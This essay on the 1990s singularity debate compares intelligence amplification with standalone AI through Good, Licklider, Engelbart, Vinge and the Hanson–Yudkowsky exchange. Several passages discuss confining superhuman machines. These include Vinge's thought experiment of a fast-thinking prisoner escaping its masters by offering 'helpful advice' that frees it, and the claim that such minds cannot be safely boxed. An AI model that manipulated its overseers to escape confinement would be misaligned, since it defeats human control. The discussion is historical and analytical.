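# Intelligence amplification and artificial intelligence as routes to the singularity

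## What the 1990s debate was about

The technological singularity is the point at which intelligence greater than human drives progress, so that earlier models of the future stop working. This form of the idea comes from Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), traced the term to an opinion article Vinge published in 1983. Most people went on to argue about Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a NASA symposium and which expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. People who shared that expectation disagreed about where the intelligence would come from. Some expected engineers to build it as a machine, while others expected it to develop from people, through better tools, implants, drugs or genes, or by copying brains into computers.

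In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge quoted the passage but thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. Other writers used "singularity" more loosely, for any change too rapid to predict, or more strictly, for speed and intelligence that go to infinity in a finite time. Vinge's own claim was more modest than the strict usage or the name suggests. In *Singularity*, a message from September 1998, Vinge (1998) claimed only that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of some further years of technical progress, and that progress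 under such an intelligence would be harder to understand than past advances.

Both points are compatible with a machine, an altered person or a network of people, and so is the usual definition of superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, drafted an entry on the subject for a list of frequently asked questions. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at almost everything, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It could be a neural network, a group of linked computers or a human brain with extra circuitry, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, excluded companies and the scientific community. They accomplish things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do worse than a single brain.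 For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By this standard, a crowd of clever people with good computers is not yet a superintelligence.

### The routes

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

- Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities.
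- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find means to improve the natural human intellect.

An awake computer is an example of standalone AI, a machine intelligence with no human mind as a component. Vinge observed that people who spoke of creating superhuman beings usually imagined an AI project. He called the contrasting approach, through networks and interfaces, intelligence amplification (IA). The term also fits biological enhancement, which likewise aims to raise the intelligence of people, alone or in groups. Vinge thought IA was probably the easier route, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. His earlier fiction had also favored IA. Hal Finney (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, pointed out that the singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned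 in Realtime* seems to come from technology that gives people something like telepathy and joins them in a group mind, rather than from advanced AI.

Vinge's four routes don't include uploading, which others treated as a fifth. Uploading means copying a particular brain's structure and state into a computer model that then behaves as the brain did. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, described three stages: scan the brain in sufficient detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan and combine it with computational models of the different types of neuron, then run the whole structure on a powerful computer. An upload is hard to classify because it starts from a person, which puts it near IA, but ends as software. In another draft entry for the same list, Bostrom (1998) noted that uploads could run at whatever speed their hardware allowed, keep backups and reproduce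 by copying themselves. Enthusiasts disagreed about whether the original person would survive the transfer, but an upload could be superintelligent either way.

The line between amplified people and artificial minds depends partly on definitions. Chalmers stipulated that a brain with computational implants counts as artificial. If such an implant made a person smarter than anyone alive, the result would be a success for IA in Vinge's terms and a greater-than-human AI in Chalmers's. For the 1990s debate, the more useful test is whether the system includes a human mind or at least started from one.

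### Good's intelligence explosion

Much of the urgency came from an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. He gave it its best-known form in 1965, though Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, found him describing the same mechanism in 1959. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in three steps:

1. Suppose that a machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
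2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. Those better machines can design better ones still, and the process runs away, leaving human intelligence far behind.

Good called runaway growth in machine intelligence an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

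Until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, Good expected the best intellectual feats to come from people and computers working in very close partnership. The computer would supply speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and the person would supply imagination. He thought a chess player could already work effectively with a computer in this way. Good therefore saw amplification as a stage on the way to the machine, while Vinge saw it as a possible route to the singularity in its own right.

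Chalmers later set out the argument more formally, which makes its weak point easier to see. In his version, the first machine more intelligent than any human builds a successor that exceeds it by at least some fixed margin, each successor does the same, and enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. The argument depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. This may be false, because intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish. If a gain of 10 per cent in one generation yields 5 per cent in the next, 2.5 per cent in the one after, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Good's definition does not rule out this kind of endless improvement without an explosion, so his claim that an explosion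 would "unquestionably" occur was too strong.

The reasoning does not require a machine. If surgeons or geneticists raised the intelligence of other surgeons and geneticists, those people might find enhancements that nobody finds now. Chalmers allowed for an intelligence explosion that begins this way.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two meanings of "more intelligent than a human". One, weak superhumanity, is a human-like mind that runs faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time the prisoners would surely devise an escape, and each of those years would last about half a minute for the masters. From this he argued that nobody could safely confine even a weakly superhuman machine.

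Strong superhumanity is a mind that is better in kind. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. He plainly expected the answer to be no, and suspected that a strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in a similar way. He could not say exactly what such a mind would be like, but he complained that many speculations about superintelligence assumed only a faster mind.

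Bostrom adopted the distinction in his FAQ entry, calling the two kinds weak and strong superintelligence. His example of the weak kind was an upload running a thousand times as fast as a biological brain. Unlike Vinge, he cautioned that the line between the two kinds may not be clear-cut.

The difference matters because a second runaway argument concerns speed alone, which would yield only weak superhumanity however far it went. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught writer on AI, restated it in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines of human ability take over the design. Their first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series fits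 into four years. Physical limits would stop the series at some point. Chalmers pointed out that this speed explosion and Good's intelligence explosion could each occur without the other.

### Who took part

Most of this discussion took place outside universities. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute's mailing list became the main meeting place for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits. More and the economist Robin Hanson were regulars, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky had joined the discussion by the later 1990s. Many of the forecasts relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power. The fullest exchange began when Hanson (1998) invited 34 people, including Good and Moravec, to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion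 of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did so, Vinge replied, and the list then debated the idea for two weeks in September 1998. In 2005, Bostrom conceded that the quality of postings on such lists varied, but thought the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in print.

Many of these people had a personal stake in the answer. In his FAQ entry, Bostrom wrote that transhumanists tend to want to "grow into and become superintelligences themselves", and that they hoped to do so by gradually augmenting their brains or by uploading. Augmentation would start with supposed smart drugs, mental techniques, wearable computers and software that filters information, and later use brain implants. The day after he posted the draft, a reader of the list compared the choice to Bruce Sterling's fictional rivalry of "shapers vs mechs", between those who remake their biology and those who merge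 with machines (Entropyfoe, 1998, *Super intelligences*). One draft is weak evidence of what a whole movement wanted, but more than fifty people commented on drafts of the FAQ, and Bostrom later described the finished document as a consensus or near-consensus.

The entry also contains a tension that ran through the whole debate. Transhumanists wanted one route to superintelligence, but another might arrive first. When Bostrom explained how superintelligence would come about, he wrote mostly about machines. Computers would match the brain's power, neuroscience would reveal the brain's learning rules, and a neural network would then learn from experience as a child does. But when he described what transhumanists hoped for themselves, he wrote about augmentation and uploading.

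### Three questions for every route

Comparing the routes requires asking how hard each one is, how fast it improves once begun, and how safe its result would be.

Informed people in the 1990s disagreed widely about how hard standalone AI would be to build, even about the hardware it needed. Vinge reported on a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. A minority there thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most agreed with Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case those computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. The software was a further problem, and the other routes had obstacles in surgery, genetics or brain scanning.

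A route that is easy to start on may not lead far. Chalmers asked whether a method of producing intelligence is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction reliably makes human-level minds, but it is not extendible in any obvious way. Brain emulation is not extendible by itself either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent, though people could run the copy faster or try to modify it. A learning program is a better candidate, because its makers can improve the algorithm or extend the training. Yudkowsky's proposed "seed AI" would take this further by starting below human level and redesigning itself. Enhanced brains fall somewhere in between. They might discover further enhancements, but slow biological tissue and the brain's inherited design would limit them, and Chalmers suspected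 that they would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion.

The routes also differ in safety. A mind that grows out of a person starts with human motives, including bad ones, while a machine starts with whatever motives its makers manage to give it. Good opened his paper by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. A few pages later, he took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that the value could be negative, since the human race might become redundant.

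## Licklider's and Engelbart's plans to augment human thinking

The term "intelligence amplification" was almost forty years old when Vinge used it, and goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a mathematically minded British psychiatrist who published a design for an "intelligence-amplifier" in 1956. TIME's *Science* column compared the machine to a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies its driver's muscle power. Ashby treated intelligence as a power of selection, so solving a problem means picking the right answer from all the possible ones. Possible answers are easy to produce because, as he noted, "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". Picking the right one is harder, and a machine may be able to do more of that selection than the person who built it.

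An amplifier of this kind needs one part that generates possibilities and another that selects among them. *Intelligence Amplification*, an entry in the online systems theory reference Principia Cybernetica Web, gives the example of a chess program. The program can never play better than its programmer if the programmer lists every good move in advance, but it can if it works out more alternatives, remembers its successes and failures, and decides faster. The programmer takes no part in the game, so this amplifier is closer to standalone AI than to what Vinge meant by IA. J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart, who developed the idea in most detail over the next few years, kept a person at the center of the system.

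### Licklider's symbiosis

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) starts from a record that Licklider, a research psychologist, tried to keep of what he did during his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He plotted graphs for hours, then saw the answer as soon as they were finished. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise, he had to calculate for several hours, because no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. Once the results were comparable, he needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted. He also found that he had been choosing problems largely by whether he could manage the clerical work.

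Licklider admitted that his notes on his own work were an inadequate sample, but they suggest how large the gain could be. If a computer had taken over all the work of preparing to think, which filled 85 per cent of his time, he could have done between six and seven times as much thinking in the same hours.

Licklider wanted a computer that could respond while a person was still working out what the question was. The computers of 1960 could not do this, because they only solved problems that somebody had already formulated in full. He imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with one. The commander would formulate the problem on the first day and spend the second with a programmer. The following week, the computer would take a few minutes to produce twenty feet of paper covered in numbers, which would only suggest a tactic to explore.

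Licklider divided the work by what people and computers each did well. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with very unlikely situations. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. It might also recognize patterns and suggest courses of action, but in a secondary role. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, using the example of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, which depends on the tree for food. He distinguished this partnership from ordinary tools, which extend a person's abilities, and from half-automated systems, in which people do whatever the engineers could not automate.

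Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what only brains could then do, and he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". Until then, he expected people and computers to make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, which left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it. Licklider added that the fifteen might be "10 or 500", but that they should be the most creative years in human history. Good took a similar view five years later.

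### Engelbart's framework

Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, was less interested in what machines would eventually do alone. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, set out to increase people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He had in mind the problems of diplomats, scientists, lawyers and designers, and he thought it unlikely that intelligence was what limited such people. Someone with a normal brain but no experience of modern life could not drive through traffic or borrow a library book. The difference lies in what the culture has supplied, which Engelbart sorted into four "augmentation means":

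- Artifacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers.
- Language is the set of concepts into which a person divides the world, with the symbols attached to them.
- Methodology is the set of procedures and strategies a person uses to solve problems.
- Training brings the person's skill with the other three to the point where they work.

Engelbart used the term "H-LAM/T system" for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. He thought that this system, rather than the person alone, does the thinking, and that engineers could redesign it.

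Engelbart (1963) explained in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* that he had at first rejected Ashby's term, "intelligence amplification." He later accepted it on the understanding that nobody's native intelligence would increase. The amplified intelligence would belong to the person and the means of augmentation together.

Engelbart pictured everything such a system does as a hierarchy of processes. Writing a memo involves planning it, developing the subject, composing the text, making copies and distributing them, plus the "executive" work of deciding what to do when. Composing breaks down further, eventually into single pencil strokes. Writing a memo is itself one step in larger processes, such as organizing a committee.

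Because the levels depend on one another, a small change near the bottom can alter everything above it. Engelbart's example was an imaginary typewriter that could use a stylus to read any line it had printed and then type the line again. At first this only saves some retyping, but easy copying also lets a writer assemble a new draft from pieces of old ones, so the first draft can set down ideas freely and in any order. The writer can then follow more complicated trains of thought and keep files of material for current work. Changes also spread downward, when a new high-level method uses a simpler ability that had no use before.

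To test the idea, Engelbart made a tool worse. He and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and compared writing with it to ordinary handwriting and typing. The brick made them slower and less precise, they had to write larger to hurry, and writing a test passage twice tired an untrained arm. Engelbart then asked what civilization would be like if this had always been the best writing tool. Record-keeping, and with it commerce and government, would have developed differently. Fewer people would have written out long calculations or carefully reasoned arguments, so fewer would have tried out sophisticated new concepts.

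The experiment measured only handwriting. The rest is a thought experiment, which Engelbart offered as intuitive support for his hypothesis that the tools people use to handle symbols shape their language and thought. It also considers only what happens when tools get worse. A tool bad enough to obstruct thinking does obvious damage, but it doesn't follow that improving an adequate tool brings an equally large benefit.

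Engelbart illustrated the better tool with an architect designing a building for a steep hillside. The architect works at a screen three feet across, assisted by a computer called the "clerk". When he points to two places on the site, the clerk shows the distance and difference in height between them. He enters an excavation, a six-inch floor slab and concrete walls, and the clerk updates the drawing as he goes. The clerk calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. It then simulates the future occupants' daily movements to find where they will get in each other's way. The finished design and the reasoning behind it go onto a tape that another architect, the builder or the client can explore and annotate. The architect has the ideas and makes the decisions throughout.

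### Bootstrapping

Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. They could work alone on realistic problems, their material was already in a form a computer could process, and anyone could check whether a program worked. Most importantly, the researchers were programmers themselves, so any tool that helped programmers would help the researchers build the next tool.

Engelbart proposed that groups of four to six people work on getting better at the programming their own research required. They would build quickly and roughly, and use each improvement at once. He thought careful measurement unnecessary at first because real gains should be obvious, but suggested a more scientific approach if none had appeared after a year or so. Later, one team would keep improving the researchers' tools, "lifting itself by the bootstraps", while another adapted the results for the outside world.

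In the 1963 version, Engelbart complained that people usually imagined only a "one-pass improvement" from computers, in which the machine speeds up a task and nothing else changes. He expected a cycle in which better handling of symbols would improve people's concepts and understanding, which would let them organize better processes, including better ways of handling symbols. He thought it reasonable to expect a gain comparable to the gain in personal mobility since the days of horses and sailing boats, but did not say that the cycle would accelerate without limit.

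### The 1968 demonstration and its aftermath

In December 1968, Engelbart showed about a thousand computer professionals at a conference in San Francisco what his laboratory had built. *engelbart* (2008), a blog post for the demonstration's fortieth anniversary, lists among its features a mouse controlling a networked computer, hypertext links, live text editing, multiple windows and teleconferencing with a shared screen. In *Doug Engelbart Introduction*, Irby recalled going to the ninety-minute session without knowing what to expect and being "completely blown away".

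The demonstration proved that the tools worked, and most are now commonplace, but it did not show that they had made the team much better at inventing further tools, which bootstrapping required. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed.

Engelbart was still pursuing the plan at the end of the 1990s. By then he put more emphasis on groups, as the title of a talk by Engelbart and Ruilifson (1999), *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence*, indicates. A listener at one of his lectures, writing in TidBITS's *Douglas Engelbart* (1998), was struck by how closely everyday computing resembled the demonstrations of the 1960s and how far it had missed his main goal. According to Knowledge Federation's *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart*, when asked in 2010 how much of his thinking had been put into practice, he answered, half joking, 3.6 per cent.

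### Why the loop did not run away

In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky used Engelbart as a test case in a long debate on their shared blog. They were arguing about whether one AI, or a small team with one, could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the process until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He suggested that Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart had understood very early how well computer tools could improve one another, knew in detail what they would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Yet the team "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything". Hanson concluded that an effective tool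 needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had traveled forward in time and seen modern software. Hanson then asked why, if UberTool is implausible, a small team of AIs should be any different.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was "insufficiently recursive". He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on how many further reactions each one sets off. If every gain produces a further gain k times as large, a first gain of g adds up to g/(1 − k) when k is less than 1. When k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. His example was a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to itself. A speed-up of 20 per cent lets it find a few more improvements in the same time, which brings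 the total to 24 per cent, then 24.8, and never more than 25.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons why k was small for Engelbart. First, most of the work of thinking happens in parts of the brain that people cannot observe or alter. A word processor makes it easier to move sentences around, but it does not help anyone to think of good ones. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of the work spent on handling the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent would be only 2 per cent. Second, a small team gets nearly all its technology from outside. If it produces only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up its progress by only half a per cent. Yudkowsky thought things might have gone differently if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

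These figures are illustrative, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading a lot into a single paper. Licklider's record suggests that the first gain might be much larger than 2 per cent, at least for some kinds of work. But the first gain could be large even if k is small, because a computer can remove the clerical 85 per cent only once. Further progress depends on the remaining 15 per cent, where a better plotting program doesn't help.

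Hanson objected that modern office workers must be far more than 10 per cent more productive than those of 1950, even at making computer tools. He also asked why only changes to the mind's own structure should count as recursive, when many inventions make further inventions easier. Yudkowsky answered that only the part of the gain that people can reinvest in making better tools matters. That is the right quantity to ask about, but neither had an estimate of it.

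Engelbart's failure fits both explanations, because his team had neither a large community of users nor a way to change its members' brains. His project was also an incomplete test of his plan, which called for new language, methods and training as well as new machines. In a remark quoted in *Doug Engelbart, Human Systems, Tribes, and Collective Wisdom*, Mark Szpakowski complained that 99 per cent of the work by Engelbart's followers had gone into the tools.

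Yudkowsky himself raised a more informative example, a program called Eurisko. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat built it in the 1980s to work by rules of thumb, and it could rewrite those rules, including the rules for rewriting rules. It became champion at a war game without ever having played a human before. By Yudkowsky's account, it was in an important sense more recursive than people or natural selection, but it still ran out of useful improvements, even with Lenat helping to weed out bad rules. Access to its own workings was therefore not enough for runaway self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought this was because Eurisko lacked insight and had started far below human intelligence. On that view, a system also needs enough intelligence to use the access. Engelbart's team had the intelligence but no access to their own workings, and in 2008 nobody could point to a system that had both.

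Hanson's explanation accounts for why a small team did not pull ahead, but it is less convincing as a case that no runaway can happen. A whole industry has the thousands of small insights that Engelbart lacked, and it uses computers to build better computers. Yudkowsky granted that in this sense Engelbart had partly succeeded, since the mouse came into use worldwide. But its effects spread slowly through many companies and became part of ordinary economic growth.

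### Superhuman intelligence as the aim

Engelbart's 1963 survey of related work mentions Ulam and Good, who both also figure in the singularity debate. Ulam had recommended that mathematicians work closely with computers, and Good had made some conjectures in 1958 about how such cooperation could help. The basic idea was familiar by the 1990s, and Vinge's route to the singularity through intimate interfaces relied on it, since he, like Engelbart, credited the intelligence to the person and machine together.

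Engelbart wanted ordinary professionals to cope better with hard problems, and he measured success by the problems they solved. Vinge and the transhumanists later wanted, or at least expected, minds beyond the human range. They also proposed raising native intelligence directly, through implants and biology. Engelbart's definition of amplification left this out, though he did remark in passing that some research might allow for "special drugs".

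Licklider expected machines to dominate only in the distant future, so he could concentrate on the interim. Vinge expected this to happen much sooner, so he saw amplification as competing with AI and drew up a list of projects to advance amplification.

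## Vinge's 1993 case for intelligence amplification

Vinge had been writing stories about amplified minds for three decades before he made a case for them in his essay. In 1962, as a senior in high school, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He recalled in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he chose this over artificial intelligence because the means seemed to be available already. Remembering is retrieving information, which machines can do, and he saw no reason why hardware could not add to human reasoning too. His younger sister thought the plot was dull, except for the chimpanzee that the scientists experiment on first, so he wrote about the chimpanzee and saved the man for a sequel.

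"Bookworm, Run!" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in 1966. Its hero, Norman, is a chimpanzee whose brain works together with a powerful computer. The computer accidentally stays connected to the US government's central files, so Norman can recall every secret the country has. But he has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old, and facts come to him faster than he can sort them. For example, when he tries to remember a password, he gets a technical report on the mathematics of passwords.

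Vinge never wrote the sequel. When he tried something similar, the editor John W. Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story. In an afterword quoted in *Vinge law*, Vinge wrote that he had started from a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "over an abyss". A writer cannot work out what a mind greater than his own would do, so extrapolation fails once such minds exist, and history reaches "a kind of singularity". Vinge therefore traced the idea of the singularity to a story about amplification.

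Most of Vinge's early fiction used intelligence amplification. Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, found computer attachments to human brains in "True Names", *The Peace War* and *Marooned in Realtime*, and genetic enhancement in *Tatja Grimm's World*. Replying to Finney in 1998, Yudkowsky noted that superhuman beings of pure AI appear only in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He thought amplification suited stories because it would take off slowly, as technology improved people and people then improved the technology. To fit self-improving AIs into a novel, Vinge had to invent regions of the galaxy that limit how intelligent anything can be. Being convenient for a novelist doesn't make amplification more likely, and Yudkowsky expected the real singularity to come from AI.

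### Why Vinge thought amplification was easier

In the essay, Vinge asked his readers to recognize that research on networks and interfaces was as profound as AI research, and potentially as wild. He did not want anyone to neglect AI, since advances in either field would often help the other. His case that IA was very likely the easier road rests on four premises:

1. IA is already under way, mostly without its developers recognizing it.
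2. Humans come with the hardest development problems already solved.
3. Building up from within ourselves ought to be easier than finding out what we are and then building machines that are all of that.
4. Biology offers precedents for new forms of life that grow out of older ones.

Vinge counted every improvement in people's ability to find information and pass it on as an increase over natural intelligence. By that definition, IA has been under way for a long time, but it was also under way when printers began selling cheap books, and no superhuman mind resulted. His more specific evidence was that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. But test designers write their questions for unaided people, so full marks would show that the person and workstation together exceeded what the test could measure, not that they could outperform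 the best human minds in practically every field.

The claim about development problems is true in the sense that people can already see, talk, plan and learn, and in 1993 no machine came close to doing all of these. But a working solution helps engineers only if they can extend it. Yudkowsky's later objection to Engelbart's loop, that most thinking happens in parts of the brain that people can neither observe nor alter, applies here too.

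Vinge's comparison of intelligence amplification with AI depends on his assumption that AI's builders would have to work out what a human mind is before they could reproduce it. Yet elsewhere in the same essay he imagined a breakthrough surprising researchers who were "just tweaking some parameters", and adjusting parameters does not require a theory of the mind.

Vinge later moved further from the assumption. In annotations from 2003, he wrote that the strongest argument against the singularity was the possibility that nobody would manage to organize powerful hardware into superhuman behavior. He half-jokingly proposed a law under which software effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness. Hardware a thousand times better would then bring only three times the gain of hardware ten times better. One possible way around this limit was to "teach" machines or let them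 develop as embryos do, and he considered progress with such biological methods one of the two trends most worth watching. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he included evolution, embryology and teaching among his models for future programming.

The neural networks behind the AI systems of 2026 learned most of their abilities in training, and their makers still only partly understand how they work. People did not have to understand themselves before building capable machines, which removes Vinge's main reason for expecting IA to be easier than AI.

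Vinge called his biological precedent conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had proposed that the first things to evolve on Earth were mineral crystals, whose flaws acted as simple genes. In *Life's Crystal Code*, he explained that the system of nucleic acids and proteins is too complex to have formed directly from simple ingredients, so a simpler kind of evolution must have come first. Bullard, Freudenthal and colleagues (2007), in *Test of Cairns-Smith’s ‘crystals-as-genes’ hypothesis*, split "mother" crystals and looked for inherited growth patterns in the "daughters". They concluded that the field needed a molecular account of how the underlying defects form. *The idea that life began as clay crystals is 50 years old* mentions only a handful of experiments on the hypothesis in half a century.

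Even if Cairns-Smith was right, his theory is an awkward precedent for people who hope to take part in the singularity, because humans correspond to the crystals in Vinge's analogy. According to the theory, biological molecules first helped the crystals to replicate, then became able to replicate by themselves and left the crystals behind.

His other example, the biologist Lynn Margulis's work on mutualism, has better support. Biologists now accept her view that the mitochondria in our cells descend from free-living bacteria. But neither example shows that it is easier to develop something new from something old, because natural selection can only modify what already exists, while engineers can also design something entirely new.

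### The research projects

Vinge wanted researchers to take up projects with less immediate use than ordinary interface design but more bearing on superhuman intelligence. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the original symposium text, described them a little more fully than the version he published in *Whole Earth Review*:

- Team automation would give people a part in problems that they usually leave to machines. His example was hill-climbing, in which a program looks for the best combination of many variables by repeatedly moving to a slightly better one. With suitable displays and controls, human intuition might help the search. He also wanted chess tournaments to admit human-computer teams, to see whether a person could get something even better out of a program that already beat almost everyone.
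- In art, he proposed a real merging of the machine's ability to generate images with a person's taste. Most existing tools only saved artists labor.
- Decision support systems, which advise people on their choices, seemed to him too much like oracles. The user should guide the program as much as the program informs the user.
- Groupware, or software for people working together, should make a team more effective than its members. Vinge suggested treating the group as a "combination organism" and inventing rules of order that would separate people's expertise from their egos. He warned that in politics, such software would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.
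- The Internet was progressing fastest, and he thought it might bring about the singularity before anything else. He believed that the computer systems of the day would have broken down under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, a network of discussion groups where the people who ran those systems could get help.
- Direct neural links would begin with artificial limbs and slow connections for stroke patients, and might eventually carry far more information.

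He also listed portable access to computers and networks, but companies already had good commercial reasons to work on that.

The neural projects complicate the claim that humans come with the hard problems solved. A slow link might work without much knowledge of the brain, because people could learn to use whichever neurons the electrodes reached. A fast link through the optic nerve would require engineers to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous number of electrodes very precisely. Adding a new channel alongside the existing ones would be much harder.

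Vinge suggested putting the connection in place while the brain was forming. He proposed experiments on animal embryos, which might in the long run produce animals with additional senses and "interesting intellectual abilities", though he expected no success for IA in the first years. So the closer the link, the more its designers need the self-understanding that Vinge hoped IA could do without. His approach would also not help anyone whose brain had already developed.

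### Whether amplification would be safer

Vinge turned to IA after rejecting the ways he knew to make a standalone AI safe. He thought governments could not stop the technology, because each advance in automation is so advantageous that banning it only ensures someone else gets it first. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge responded with his thought experiment about the fast-thinking prisoner, who in the symposium text escapes by offering "helpful advice" that incidentally sets him free.

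Makers might instead build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws that govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to work would leave the machine clearly less capable than one without them, and that human competition would therefore favor the more dangerous machines.

Vinge had hoped that IA would provide some clearly safer approaches, since it lets people take part in the change, but he could not conclude that it did. He was sure of little except that people should consider his proposals, which might give them more options. Some looked "a little scary on their face", and one of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also argued that millions of years of evolution have made humans see competition as deadly. He thought much of this deadliness might be unnecessary in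 a modern world where losers adopt the winners' tricks and join their enterprises, but people would bring it with them. A being built from scratch might be much more benign than one based on "fang and talon". In the symposium text, Vinge adds that even the egalitarian-sounding prospect of an Internet that wakes up along with all mankind could be a nightmare.

Vinge's objections to AI also apply to amplified people. The prisoner in his thought experiment has a human mind, so if a fast machine can't be confined, neither can a person who thinks equally fast. Anyone who accepted limits on an enhancement would also be at a competitive disadvantage. Vinge said only that a being built from scratch need not inherit human rivalry, and he gave no method for making it benign. It might not need rules if its makers gave it good motives, but they would face the same competitive pressure that he expected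 to defeat the rules. His arguments do not settle which route is safer, and he was right to leave the matter open.

IA was still closer to what Vinge would have chosen. In the best future he could imagine, humans become their own successors and treat unaltered people kindly. But he wondered how much a mind that kept growing could still feel for the person it once was.

### The talks of 2005 and 2010

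In his later talks, Vinge defended IA mainly as a way for people to stay involved. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) contrasted a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years, with a hard takeoff that might last less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff and very few in a hard one, which might result from an innocent experiment or come at the end of a military arms race.

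Intelligence amplification appealed to Vinge partly because thousands of researchers were already working on it, including many who never thought about the singularity. He thought it might also help researchers keep up as the runaway approached, and that together with the Internet it could involve very many thoughtful people. He acknowledged that this might not slow the transition, but thought it could give people some chance to consider and control what was happening.

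Vinge then gave his friend Mike Gannis's case against IA. Humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, while machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. If people did turn themselves into gods, Gannis would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted everything except that last point, and offered two partial remedies. Nobody could ban secret military research on IA, so society should strongly encourage public research. As many people as possible should also benefit from it, because humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom. Wide access would make a sinister elite less likely, but it would not remove the evolved rivalry, because everyone who received the enhancement would still have it.

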